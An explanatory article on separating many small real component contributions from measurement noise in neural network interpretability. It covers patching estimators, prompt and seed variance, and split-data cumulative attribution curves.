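# Telling many small real contributions from measurement noise in neural networks

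## What a component's contribution is and when many small ones form a tail

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers often begin by picking one behaviour and scoring every part of the network by how much it contributes. A few parts usually score high, and very many score close to zero. Researchers then usually explain the few and ignore the rest. This is safe if the small scores are noise, but they could also be hundreds of real contributions, each too small to see by itself, that together produce much of the behaviour.

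### Scoring one part of a network

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model computes a number called a logit for each possible next word, and words with higher logits are more probable. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

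The choice of measure matters a good deal for small contributions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors logit difference over the alternatives, partly because the parts of a language model add their outputs into a running sum and the logit difference is an almost linear function of that sum. A small addition therefore produces a small change in the logit difference. Accuracy can miss such additions because it only records whether an answer is right or wrong. Many parts typically contribute to an answer and no single one decides it, so accuracy gives zero to every part that doesn't change the outcome on its own.

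A component is any part of the network that a researcher scores separately. It can be an attention head (a unit that moves information between words; GPT-2 small has 144), a neuron, a learned feature, a single weight, or an edge (a connection from one part to another). The way the researcher divides the network into components is called the basis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neurons, heads and layers are all poor candidates for the natural unit, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span layers. Any count of the components that matter therefore depends on the basis.

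To score a component, researchers remove its influence by replacing its output, which is called ablation, and measure how the logit difference changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output level. Mean ablation uses the average output over a reference set of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses learned constants.

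Activation patching takes the replacement from a matched counterfactual prompt, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name repeats and the task has no answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break the procedure into three runs. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and stores its internal values, does the same on the counterfactual prompt, and then runs the model once more with one component's value swapped between the two. If $M(x)$ is the logit difference on prompt $x$, and $M(x;\, c \leftarrow x')$ is the logit difference when component $c$ takes its value from the counterfactual $x'$, the contribution score is

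$$s_c(x, x') = M(x) - M(x;\, c \leftarrow x').$$

If replacing a head lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.51, the head's score is 0.05. The reverse swap restores the original value in the counterfactual run, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one of them brings the answer back even though corrupting one of them changes nothing.

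The matched prompt is used to keep the rest of the model's activity the same. Neel Nanda describes a language model as a huge collection of circuits, many of which are active on any given sentence. Some are common, such as those that detect English text or predict that a name comes next. A great many are probably rare and irrelevant to almost all text. GPT-2 small, for example, has neurons for particular words in the footer of Etsy's terms and conditions. Swapping only the names leaves most of these circuits unchanged and isolates the ones that depend on who gave what to whom. Nanda adds that patching is much less informative when a circuit is spread over many heads and neurons, as it would be with a tail, than when it is sparse.

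Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching is a faster way to estimate the same effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the estimated change in the output $M$ as $\nabla_a M \cdot \delta$ when patching changes a component's value from $a$ to $a + \delta$. This is the slope of the output at $a$ times the size of the step, and the contribution score is the same number with its sign reversed. A single backward pass computes the slopes for all components. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly over the whole step.

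A circuit, in the sense most of the literature uses, is a subset of components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the now common formula

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

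where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison, the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. Their circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of 3.56, or 87% of full performance. They left the network's other main layers, the MLPs, intact throughout, so the figure concerns attention heads only. Some heads inside the circuit had effects of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

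The leading components are the few with the largest scores, and the tail is everything else. A tail is real if its components have non-zero true effects that together carry a measurable share of the behaviour. Some published results are almost all tail. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for the parts of a model behind its preference for short-term or long-term outcomes, and finds that no single component accounts for more than 0.1% of the total attribution. A preference spread over very many parts would produce this result, but in principle a lot of noise would too.

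### From one prompt to many

With the prompt and the counterfactual fixed, activation patching gives the same number every time. The noise in contribution scores comes from the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, accordingly treat a component's score as a random variable that depends on which prompt and which counterfactual the researcher happens to draw. What researchers want to know is the true average effect over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs, and what they have is the mean over $n$ of them:

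$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s_c(x,x')\,], \qquad \hat{\mu}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_c(x_i, x'_i).$$

The standard error of the estimate is $\sigma_c / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_c$, the per-prompt standard deviation, measures how much the component's score varies from prompt to prompt. An estimate typically differs from the true value by about one standard error, and by more than two about one time in twenty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

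The formula assumes independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Generating more sentences this way helps estimate the average for those 15 templates more precisely, but it doesn't show what a component does on other templates.

### Four readings of a small score

Suppose a component's average score comes out at 0.0005. There are four quite different things this could mean.

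A component's true average effect can be zero even if patching it changes the output. The patch may raise the logit difference slightly on one prompt and lower it on the next, so that the changes cancel over the whole distribution but leave a small remainder in any finite sample. The score is exactly zero every time if the component has the same value on the two prompts used for the patch, because the patch then replaces that value with itself. In a left-to-right model, this is true of everything computed at positions before the first word that differs.

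Or the component could have a small effect on every prompt, so that removing it lowers the logit difference by about 0.0005 each time. With more prompts, the estimate would then settle at 0.0005 instead of shrinking towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda describe something like this as normal, with some components that matter a lot and others that each add a little.

A large effect on a few prompts can also produce the same average. A component that contributes 0.5 on one prompt in a thousand and nothing on the others has a true average of 0.0005. About two-thirds of 400-prompt samples would contain no prompt on which it matters, so it would score zero in them. The rare circuits Nanda describes would look like this when averaged over a broad enough set of text.

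Rai and colleagues showed how easily averaging hides such differences. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, then ran a standard circuit-discovery method on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions, so the two tasks use different machinery. The mixture still yielded a single circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, and one cannot tell from these two scores that it came from a mixture. An edge that serves only one of the tasks loses about half its average score in such a mixture, and an edge that served only one prompt in a thousand would lose nearly all of it.

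Prompts within a single task can also yield very different circuits, but these differences are harder to interpret. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits found in GPT-2 on two single prompts from a grammar task. The circuits share about an eighth of their combined edges, and one of them pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the other's prompt. But Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, varying only how common the words were, and found that circuits with different edges largely performed the same function. A core shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. So an edge that appears on only some prompts may be one of several interchangeable routes.

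Finally, the score could be an artefact of the intervention. Ablation can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the output changes for reasons that have little to do with the component's function. Attribution patching is prone to the opposite error, giving a near-zero score to a component that matters. In Zhang and Wang's example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which is 4.4 times too small. *AtP* (2024) traces many such misses to saturated attention, where the gradient is near zero even though a full swap would have a large effect, and others to direct and indirect effects that cancel in the gradient. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated and directly measured edge scores correlate weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$).

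The choice of output measure can also shift scores. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same patches give the last word of a sentence's subject far more weight under probability than under logit difference. Scores can also be misleadingly low because of interactions, which are the difference between components' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes backup heads that fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128 when the definition of a single head's effect changes.

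A component's true average effect can be non-zero because it has a small effect on every prompt or a large effect on a few. Components of either kind can make up a real tail, but they would lead to different explanations. If a behaviour depends on many mechanisms that each matter on only a few prompts, it may be explained by several short accounts, one for each kind of prompt, but it can't be divided this way if the effects are spread evenly over all prompts.

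### A network with 1,000 components

An invented example of a network with 1,000 components shows the statistical difficulty. Ten components have a true average effect of 0.05 each, and the other 990 have 0.0005 each. Assuming no interactions, the ten large components contribute 0.5 and the tail contributes 990 × 0.0005 = 0.495, for a total of 0.995. Each component's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, and the researcher has 400 prompts, so the standard error of each average is 0.05/√400 = 0.0025.

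A leading component's contribution is 20 standard errors above zero, so it is easy to detect. A tail component's contribution is only a fifth of a standard error above zero, so if the estimates follow a normal curve, its measured score will be negative about 42% of the time. The researcher would need 40,000 prompts for a tail component's contribution to be two standard errors above zero. Running that many prompts for all 1,000 components would take 40 million patched runs instead of 400,000.

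In the alternative case, the ten leading components are the same, and the other 990 have a true effect of exactly zero but the same spread across prompts.

| | Real tail | Rival case |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of each leading component (10) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| True effect of each tail component (990) | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Sum of the tail | 0.495 | 0 |
| Total | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of each score | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

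The 990 small scores center on 0.0005 in one network and on zero in the other, with a spread of 0.0025 in both. Someone who looks at the components one at a time will find the same ten in both networks and reject the other 990.

In a real network, Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right answer less likely, so a tail can contain negative effects that partly cancel the positive ones. Assuming a uniform spread is also pessimistic. Méloux and colleagues measured edge scores directly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often only about half the mean. At that ratio, 400 prompts would be plenty to detect even a very small effect.

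Whether the small contributions are real matters because this research usually explains a behaviour with a short list of the leading components and what each one does. A list of the ten leading components is complete if the small scores are only noise, but it misses half of the behaviour if they come from a real tail, and the scores look much the same in both cases. A developer who disabled those ten components to remove an unwanted behaviour would succeed in the network without a tail, but would leave about half of the behaviour in place in the network with one.

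## How contribution scores vary across prompts, estimators and training seeds

In the 1,000-component example, the draw of prompts was the only source of noise, so running more prompts would eventually remove it. Real scores also depend on which kinds of prompt are in the dataset and on how the researcher estimates each effect, and more prompts don't always help with these. Suppose prompt $i$ belongs to a type $t$, such as a sentence template. A component's measured score on that prompt is the sum of four terms:

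$$\hat{s}_{c,i} = \mu_c + \tau_{c,t} + \varepsilon_{c,i} + e_{c,i}.$$

The true mean $\mu_c$ is the component's average effect over all types. The type effect $\tau_{c,t}$ is how far its average effect on type $t$ lies from that mean, and the prompt-level variation $\varepsilon_{c,i}$ is how far its effect on prompt $i$ lies from that type's average. The estimator error $e_{c,i}$ is the difference between the computed score and the score activation patching would give on the same prompt, so it is zero when the score comes from activation patching itself.

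If a researcher averages over $n$ prompts, spread evenly over $T$ randomly chosen types, and the terms vary independently, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}_c) = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

Running more prompts reduces prompt-level variation, but reducing the type effect requires more types. More prompts also reduce estimator error, but only the part that fluctuates around zero. If the estimator is too low by 0.01 on average, the final score will also be too low by 0.01, however many prompts the researcher runs.

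Suppose a component's average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.02, in addition to the spread of 0.05 across prompts in the earlier example. With Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, the template part of the standard error is 0.02/√15, or about 0.005, ten times the true effect of a tail component in that example. Going from 400 prompts to 40,000 would cut the prompt part from 0.0025 to 0.00025 but leave the template part unchanged. A researcher who makes claims only about those 15 templates can ignore the template part, because the average over those templates is the quantity they want to estimate.

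### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured edge scores directly on two tasks, the name task and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard deviation of these scores was often about half the mean. When they used gradient estimates instead of exact effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that identifying a stable circuit from a limited sample is precarious.

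These ratios are less worrying when testing only whether an effect exists. With 400 prompts, even an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has an average 20 standard errors from zero. If an edge had no true effect, its measured mean would typically be about a twentieth of its standard deviation, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean would be around 20 and almost never below 6. Although a ratio of 0.5 is typical, the smallest edges, which matter most for a tail, may have a much higher one.

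The gradient estimates generally had a smaller mean and a smaller spread than the exact effects. Their ratio of spread to mean was higher, so the mean must have shrunk more than the spread. Some of the apparent instability therefore seems to be a bias towards zero, which more prompts would not remove.

To see what happens to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They ran the full discovery procedure on each and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard overlap,

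$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. It was 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

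Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd. The average of a bootstrap sample varies about as much as the average of a fresh dataset of the same size, so sampling alone should have produced similar overlaps. Some difference between the setups probably explains the gap. For instance, the paraphrase figure leaves out subject-verb agreement (choosing a verb to match a singular or plural subject) because those prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

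Overlap can also make scores look much less stable than they are. Discovery procedures keep only the edges above a cut-off, so a tiny change in score can move an edge in or out of the circuit. Suppose 50 edges score far above a cut-off of 0.015, another 400 have true effects spread evenly between 0.010 and 0.020, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.0025. If there are $f$ edges per unit of score near the cut-off, each with standard error $s$, two independent samples will disagree on roughly $1.13 \, f s$ edges. In this example that is about 110 edges, which gives two circuits of about 250 edges an overlap of 0.64. Using four times as many prompts would raise the overlap to about 0.80 without any change in the network. A low overlap may only mean that many scores lie close together near the cut-off, which can happen whether those scores reflect real contributions or noise.

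Overlap is even more fragile for small circuits. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the circuits Méloux and colleagues found for the name task had between 3 and 12 edges. If two seven-edge circuits share six edges, they have eight distinct edges between them and their overlap is 0.75, which is below the suggested bar. On Greater-Than, two settings of the same method yielded circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%. Méloux and colleagues note that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core.

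### Errors from the gradient

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope of the output poorly approximates the whole change, as in the saturated attention that *AtP* describes. An attention head divides its attention among earlier words with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one word, the slope is only about 0.001. Suppose a patch lowers the word's attention score, the input to this function, by 10. The gradient estimate is that the word's share of attention will fall by 0.01, but it actually falls by 0.96. The component that caused the change therefore gets a score nearly 100 times too small and ends up in the tail. If the head is this focused on every prompt, averaging won't help. The remedy is to recompute the attention exactly after the patch and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two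 additional forward passes for all heads together.

A gradient estimate can also be too small when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. In two of the three neurons that *AtP* corrected most in Pythia-12B, an open language model, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total. The correction blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two effects no longer cancel in all of them. The cancellation tends to happen in different places on different prompts, so averaging over a dataset already removes some of this error and the correction helps less there.

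For whole datasets, *AtP* averages the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative scores on different prompts don't cancel. This suits its purpose of finding the largest components, but it would badly distort a measurement of the tail. If a component's scores follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, their average absolute value is about 0.04, however many prompts are used. A leading component with a true mean of 0.05 and the same spread would get about 0.058.

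*AtP* also includes a check for components that the gradient missed. The researcher patches random subsets of components and compares the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference puts an upper limit on any single missed effect, but not on their total. For example, 990 missed components with effects of up to 0.001 each could still have a combined effect of 0.99.

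Integrated gradients, the basis of the standard method called EAP-IG, measures the slope at several points between the counterfactual prompt and the original. Let $a^k$ be a component's value after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, and $g_k$ the slope of the output with respect to it at that point. The score is the average slope times the component's total change:

$$I_{\text{IG}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k.$$

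This gives every step the same weight, even though the component may do most of its changing in one of them. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher replace it with conductance, which multiplies each slope by the change that takes place during that step:

$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

Suppose a component goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the slope is 0. The output changes by 2. Conductance gives 2, but integrated gradients gives 1 because it includes the slope from the second step in its average, even though the component didn't move then.

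If the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance provably ranks the branches in the same order as patching them would, while integrated gradients can get the order wrong. The proof doesn't cover networks in which components feed into each other in more complicated ways. Conductance scores also add up to the total change in the output across any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce it, which makes them useful for measuring the tail's share.

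The researchers who developed the CEAP method tested it by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the circuits found on each set. They did this for four models and three tasks, with separate runs for each template. Circuits from different sets overlapped more with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same amount, and the two methods' circuits matched the full model about equally well. Better estimation therefore removes some of the instability, but it cannot remove the part that comes from the prompts themselves.

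### When averaging creates a false tail

Suppose a dataset contains ten types of prompt in equal numbers, and the model uses a different set of five components for each type. Each component contributes 0.5 on its own type and nothing on the others. Averaged over the whole dataset, fifty components score 0.05 each and none stands out. The average is correct, and more prompts wouldn't change it, but it makes ten short mechanisms look like one behaviour spread over fifty small parts. Each component's type effect, meaning its score on a type minus its overall average, is +0.45 on its own type and −0.05 on the other nine.

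The spread of the scores can help detect this. Each of these components has a standard deviation of 0.15, three times its mean. In general, a component whose standard deviation is $r$ times its mean must affect at least $1/(1+r^2)$ of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues often found a ratio of 0.5 in exact edge scores. Edges with that ratio must affect at least 80% of the prompts, so they can't be specialists that each serve one in ten prompt types. But both tasks in that study use a narrow range of sentences, and a broader dataset could give a different result.

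The wording of a prompt seems to affect which edges a model uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Averaging over two equal groups of this kind would double the number of components and halve their scores. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks. The researchers argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the possible templates.

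They also examined models that OpenAI researchers had trained to keep most of their weights at zero, to see whether this made different templates share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between entirely different tasks, by a similar amount in one comparison. The models may therefore have been reusing a few parts for everything.

Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits still worked on other variants of a task, which is more informative than comparing lists of edges. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness was larger than resampling the test prompts would explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on the other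 variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In the ten-type example, neither circuit would work on the other variant in any pair.

Partial differences between variants thus seem much more common than completely separate mechanisms, but they can still be large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on finding the eighth. Edge overlap would have predicted these results poorly, as its median was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one.

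Researchers often don't know the relevant types in advance, so Rai and colleagues tried to recover them by grouping prompts with similar edge scores. This worked well for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. All the name-task prompts and 87–99% of the questions about objects in boxes ended up in groups dominated by one variant. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Grouping may therefore reveal a false tail if the mechanisms differ sharply but miss it if they partly overlap.

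In the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, by contrast, different edges did not mean different mechanisms. They searched for circuits using words from four frequency bands, running each search three times with fresh data. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 depending on the model. Only 1–2% of the edges found in just one band were stable across the repeated searches.

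Adding such edges as a group to the edges that all bands shared raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the smallest model and 76 in the largest, far more than adding the same number of random edges did. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band where the edges were found. An edge can therefore be missing from the next sample's circuit and still belong to a group that contributes substantially to the behaviour. To check that its tests could detect real specialization, the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these transformers, the circuits differed in function as well as in their edges.

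These findings are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were, not how the sentences were built. Copying a rare word probably takes the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first. To tell which case applies, a researcher can average the scores within each type, check whether fewer components account for most of the effect than in the overall average, and then test each type's components on the other types. This needs more data than a single overall average, because splitting 400 prompts evenly among ten types leaves only 40 per type and raises the standard error in the earlier example from 0.0025 to about 0.008.

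The tail's share also depends on how strongly the model responds to a prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that scores were spread over more edges on prompts where switching from the counterfactual to the original changed the output only a little. On prompts with a stronger response, the leading edges had much higher scores, while the small scores differed only mildly. Two datasets with the same templates could therefore have tails of different relative size because one has more prompts with a weak response. This pattern doesn't establish that the small scores are real, since background effects unrelated to the task could also stay about the same while the leading scores grew.

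### Comparing networks trained from different seeds

Training usually starts from random weights, and a network retrained from a different random seed may use different parts for the same task. The fifth head in layer 9 of one network doesn't correspond to the fifth head in layer 9 of another, because the label only gives a position and training doesn't tie positions to functions. If a researcher averaged scores by label over ten networks that each rely on three heads in different places, up to thirty heads would get small average scores, producing another false tail.

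Heads can change roles within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models through training and found that different heads could carry out the same step at different times while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

Comparisons across seeds should therefore focus on the size and shape of the tail rather than which components are in it. Researchers can sort each network's scores and compare, for example, the tenth-largest score, the number of components needed for 90% of the effect, or the share of the effect outside the top ten. For a claim about a training method, each network is a single observation. Testing one network on ten thousand more prompts would measure its tail better but wouldn't show how much tails vary between networks.

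He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a string of zeros and ones one digit at a time and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. For every set of units, the researchers swapped in the values from a different string and recorded how often the output followed that string. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They computed the success rates over all 512 possible combinations of inputs, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. Someone who trained only one network would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding a two-unit circuit, and wouldn't have known that three units was more common.

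The cut-off may account for some of the variation. In one network, the smallest set went from four units to three between two training checkpoints because the best set of three had just passed the 90% cut-off. He and colleagues also tested five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their seed. On the name task, two attention heads were enough in every model at a cut-off of 90%, but some models needed three at 95%.

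These experiments count leading components and don't measure a tail. Six units are too few to have one, and in the GPT-2 models the test only checks whether the model switches to the other name. A pair of heads can pass even if a hundred others each add a little to the logit difference. A more direct test would score all 144 heads in each of the five models and compare the sorted lists. If the small scores made up a similar share in all five, this would suggest the tail isn't an accident of one training run. It could still be an artefact of the method, because an estimator with a consistent bias would make the same error in every network. Ruling this out takes a null control, a measurement in which the true effects are known to be zero.

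## Cumulative attribution curves and how noise distorts them

Researchers often plot contribution scores as a cumulative curve, the running total as components are added from largest to smallest. A claim like "the top ten heads explain 80% of the effect" is one point on this curve. If the curve levels off early, a short list of components seems to be enough to explain the effect. A curve that keeps climbing may reflect many small real contributions, but noise can also make it climb, and a curve of absolute scores can look almost the same whether or not the small contributions are real.

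### Building the curve

The researcher averages each component's score over the prompts, sorts the $N$ components, adds up the first $k$ scores and divides by a total $D$. If $\hat{\mu}_{(j)}$ is the score in $j$th place, the height of the curve at $k$ is

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat{\mu}_{(j)}.$$

For a curve of absolute scores, the researcher drops the minus signs before sorting and adding, and $D$ is the sum of all the absolute scores. This curve can only rise and always ends at 1. A head that makes the right answer less likely counts the same as one that makes it more likely.

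A curve of signed scores, sorted from most positive to most negative, climbs until the scores turn negative and then falls. Before division by $D$, it ends at the sum of all the scores.

A curve of measured performance comes from ablating components, not from adding up their scores. At each $k$, the researcher either keeps the top $k$ components and ablates the others, or ablates the top $k$ and keeps the others, then measures how much of the behaviour remains. Interactions between components can make the result differ from a running total of their scores. The scores and the curve may also come from different interventions. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) scored each head by estimating the effect of restoring it alone in a corrupted run, but produced the performance curve by removing more and more heads from intact runs. The researchers therefore used the curve to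 measure the effect on behaviour.

### How noise inflates the curve

In the 1,000-component example, ten leading components have a true effect of 0.05 each, and with 400 prompts every score has a standard error of 0.0025. If the other 990 components have no true effect, their scores are negative as often as positive, but taking absolute values stops them from canceling. The average absolute value of a normal variable centered on zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so each of these components adds about 0.0020, and together they add 1.97. The ten leading components therefore account for 0.5 out of 2.47, or 20% of the total.

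If each of the 990 has a true effect of 0.0005 instead, the average absolute score barely changes, because the effect is much smaller than the noise. The tail now adds 2.01, and the top ten still account for 20%. The true sums of the two tails differ by 0.495, but the absolute totals differ by only 0.04.

Averaging over more prompts eventually separates the two cases, with and without a tail of small real contributions. If every component has a per-prompt standard deviation of $\sigma$, noise alone adds about $0.8\,N\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to the sum of absolute values over $N$ components and $n$ prompts. With 40,000 prompts, the top ten components account for 72% of that sum without a tail and 50% with one. This works only if the researcher averages across prompts before taking absolute values, whereas *AtP* takes absolute values on each prompt first.

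Noise in signed scores cancels only once the researcher has added all of them. In the network without a tail, about 495 of the 990 tail components score above zero by chance, and sorting puts these right after the ten leading ones. They add about 0.99, so the curve climbs from 0.5 to about 1.5, three times the true total. The negative scores then bring it back to about 0.5. If the researcher plotted only the first few hundred components, the noise would look like a large real tail.

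Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. A component's rank depends on its true effect plus its error, so a component that ranks high among similar ones probably has a positive error. The highest of the 990 scores is typically about 0.008, even though every true effect is zero. Together, the first ten tail components add about 0.07, more than a leading component does.

Researchers can also sort by absolute size but keep the signs when adding. Without a real tail, positive and negative errors are then equally likely at each rank, so the curve stays near 0.5 on average. But this ordering exaggerates the first part of a real tail. In the example with a real tail, the first ten tail components would add about 0.04 instead of 0.005, so the tail would look much more concentrated than it is.

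### Ranking and adding on separate prompts

The bias disappears if the ranking and the totals come from different prompts. The researcher splits the prompts at random into halves $A$ and $B$, ranks the components by their scores on $A$, and adds up their scores on $B$ in that order:

$$S_{\text{split}}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat{\mu}^{B}_{c_j}, \qquad c_j = \text{the component in } j\text{th place on } A.$$

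A component that ranked high on $A$ by luck gets a new error on $B$, which averages zero whatever the component's rank. The expected height of the curve is therefore the sum of the selected components' true effects. After the ten leading components, the curve stays flat on average unless there is a real tail, in which case each further component adds 0.0005 on average and the curve rises to 0.995. Halving the data raises the standard error to about 0.0035, but the leading components are still 14 standard errors above zero and easy to rank.

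| | Real tail | No real tail |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten's share of the absolute total | 20% | 20% |
| Signed curve on the same prompts, highest point | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Signed curve on the same prompts, end | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Split-data curve after ten components | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split-data curve, end | 0.995 | 0.5 |

The signed curve on the same prompts also ends at the right height, since the sum of all the scores doesn't depend on their order. But splitting makes the curve unbiased before the end too, so its shape can be interpreted. A straight climb, as in this example, means that the ranking doesn't show which tail components matter more. A steep climb that then levels off means that a limited group of components accounts for most of the tail. If the curve clearly falls at the end, some components really do work against the behaviour.

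Swapping the halves and averaging the two curves makes better use of the data. If errors are independent across components, averaging lowers the standard error of the tail's total from about 0.11 to about 0.08.

The split-data curve tends to make the behaviour look slightly less concentrated than it is. The top $k$ components in a noisy ranking can't have a larger total true effect than the true best $k$, so on average the curve lies at or below the one the true effects would give. The signed curve on the same prompts lies at or above the true curve, because its $k$ components are the ones that scored highest on those prompts. Plotting both gives a rough range for the true curve.

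The ranking is probably much less reliable in the tail than at the top. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gradient estimates and direct patching gave nearly the same effect sizes for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B (a correlation of 0.98), and their top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the correlation between the two full rankings was 0.60. We would expect this if most scores were too close together to rank reliably, although the comparison is between two estimators on the same trials, not two samples of prompts.

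The two halves must also be independent samples of whatever the claim generalizes over. If both halves use the same 15 templates, each component's error from the choice of templates is the same in both, so the split can't remove it. For a claim about templates in general, the researcher should put all of a template's prompts in the same half. A performance curve also needs separate prompts for ranking and testing, since components that helped by chance on the ranking prompts will appear to help again if tested on them.

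### Putting a band on the curve

A bootstrap estimates how much the curve would change with other prompts. The researcher takes a table of scores with one row per prompt and one column per component, and splits the rows into halves. They resample the rows within each half with replacement, then rank the components and add up their scores again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the curve's heights at each $k$ forms a band. The band is calculated separately for each $k$, so a curve can fall outside it at some $k$ by chance.

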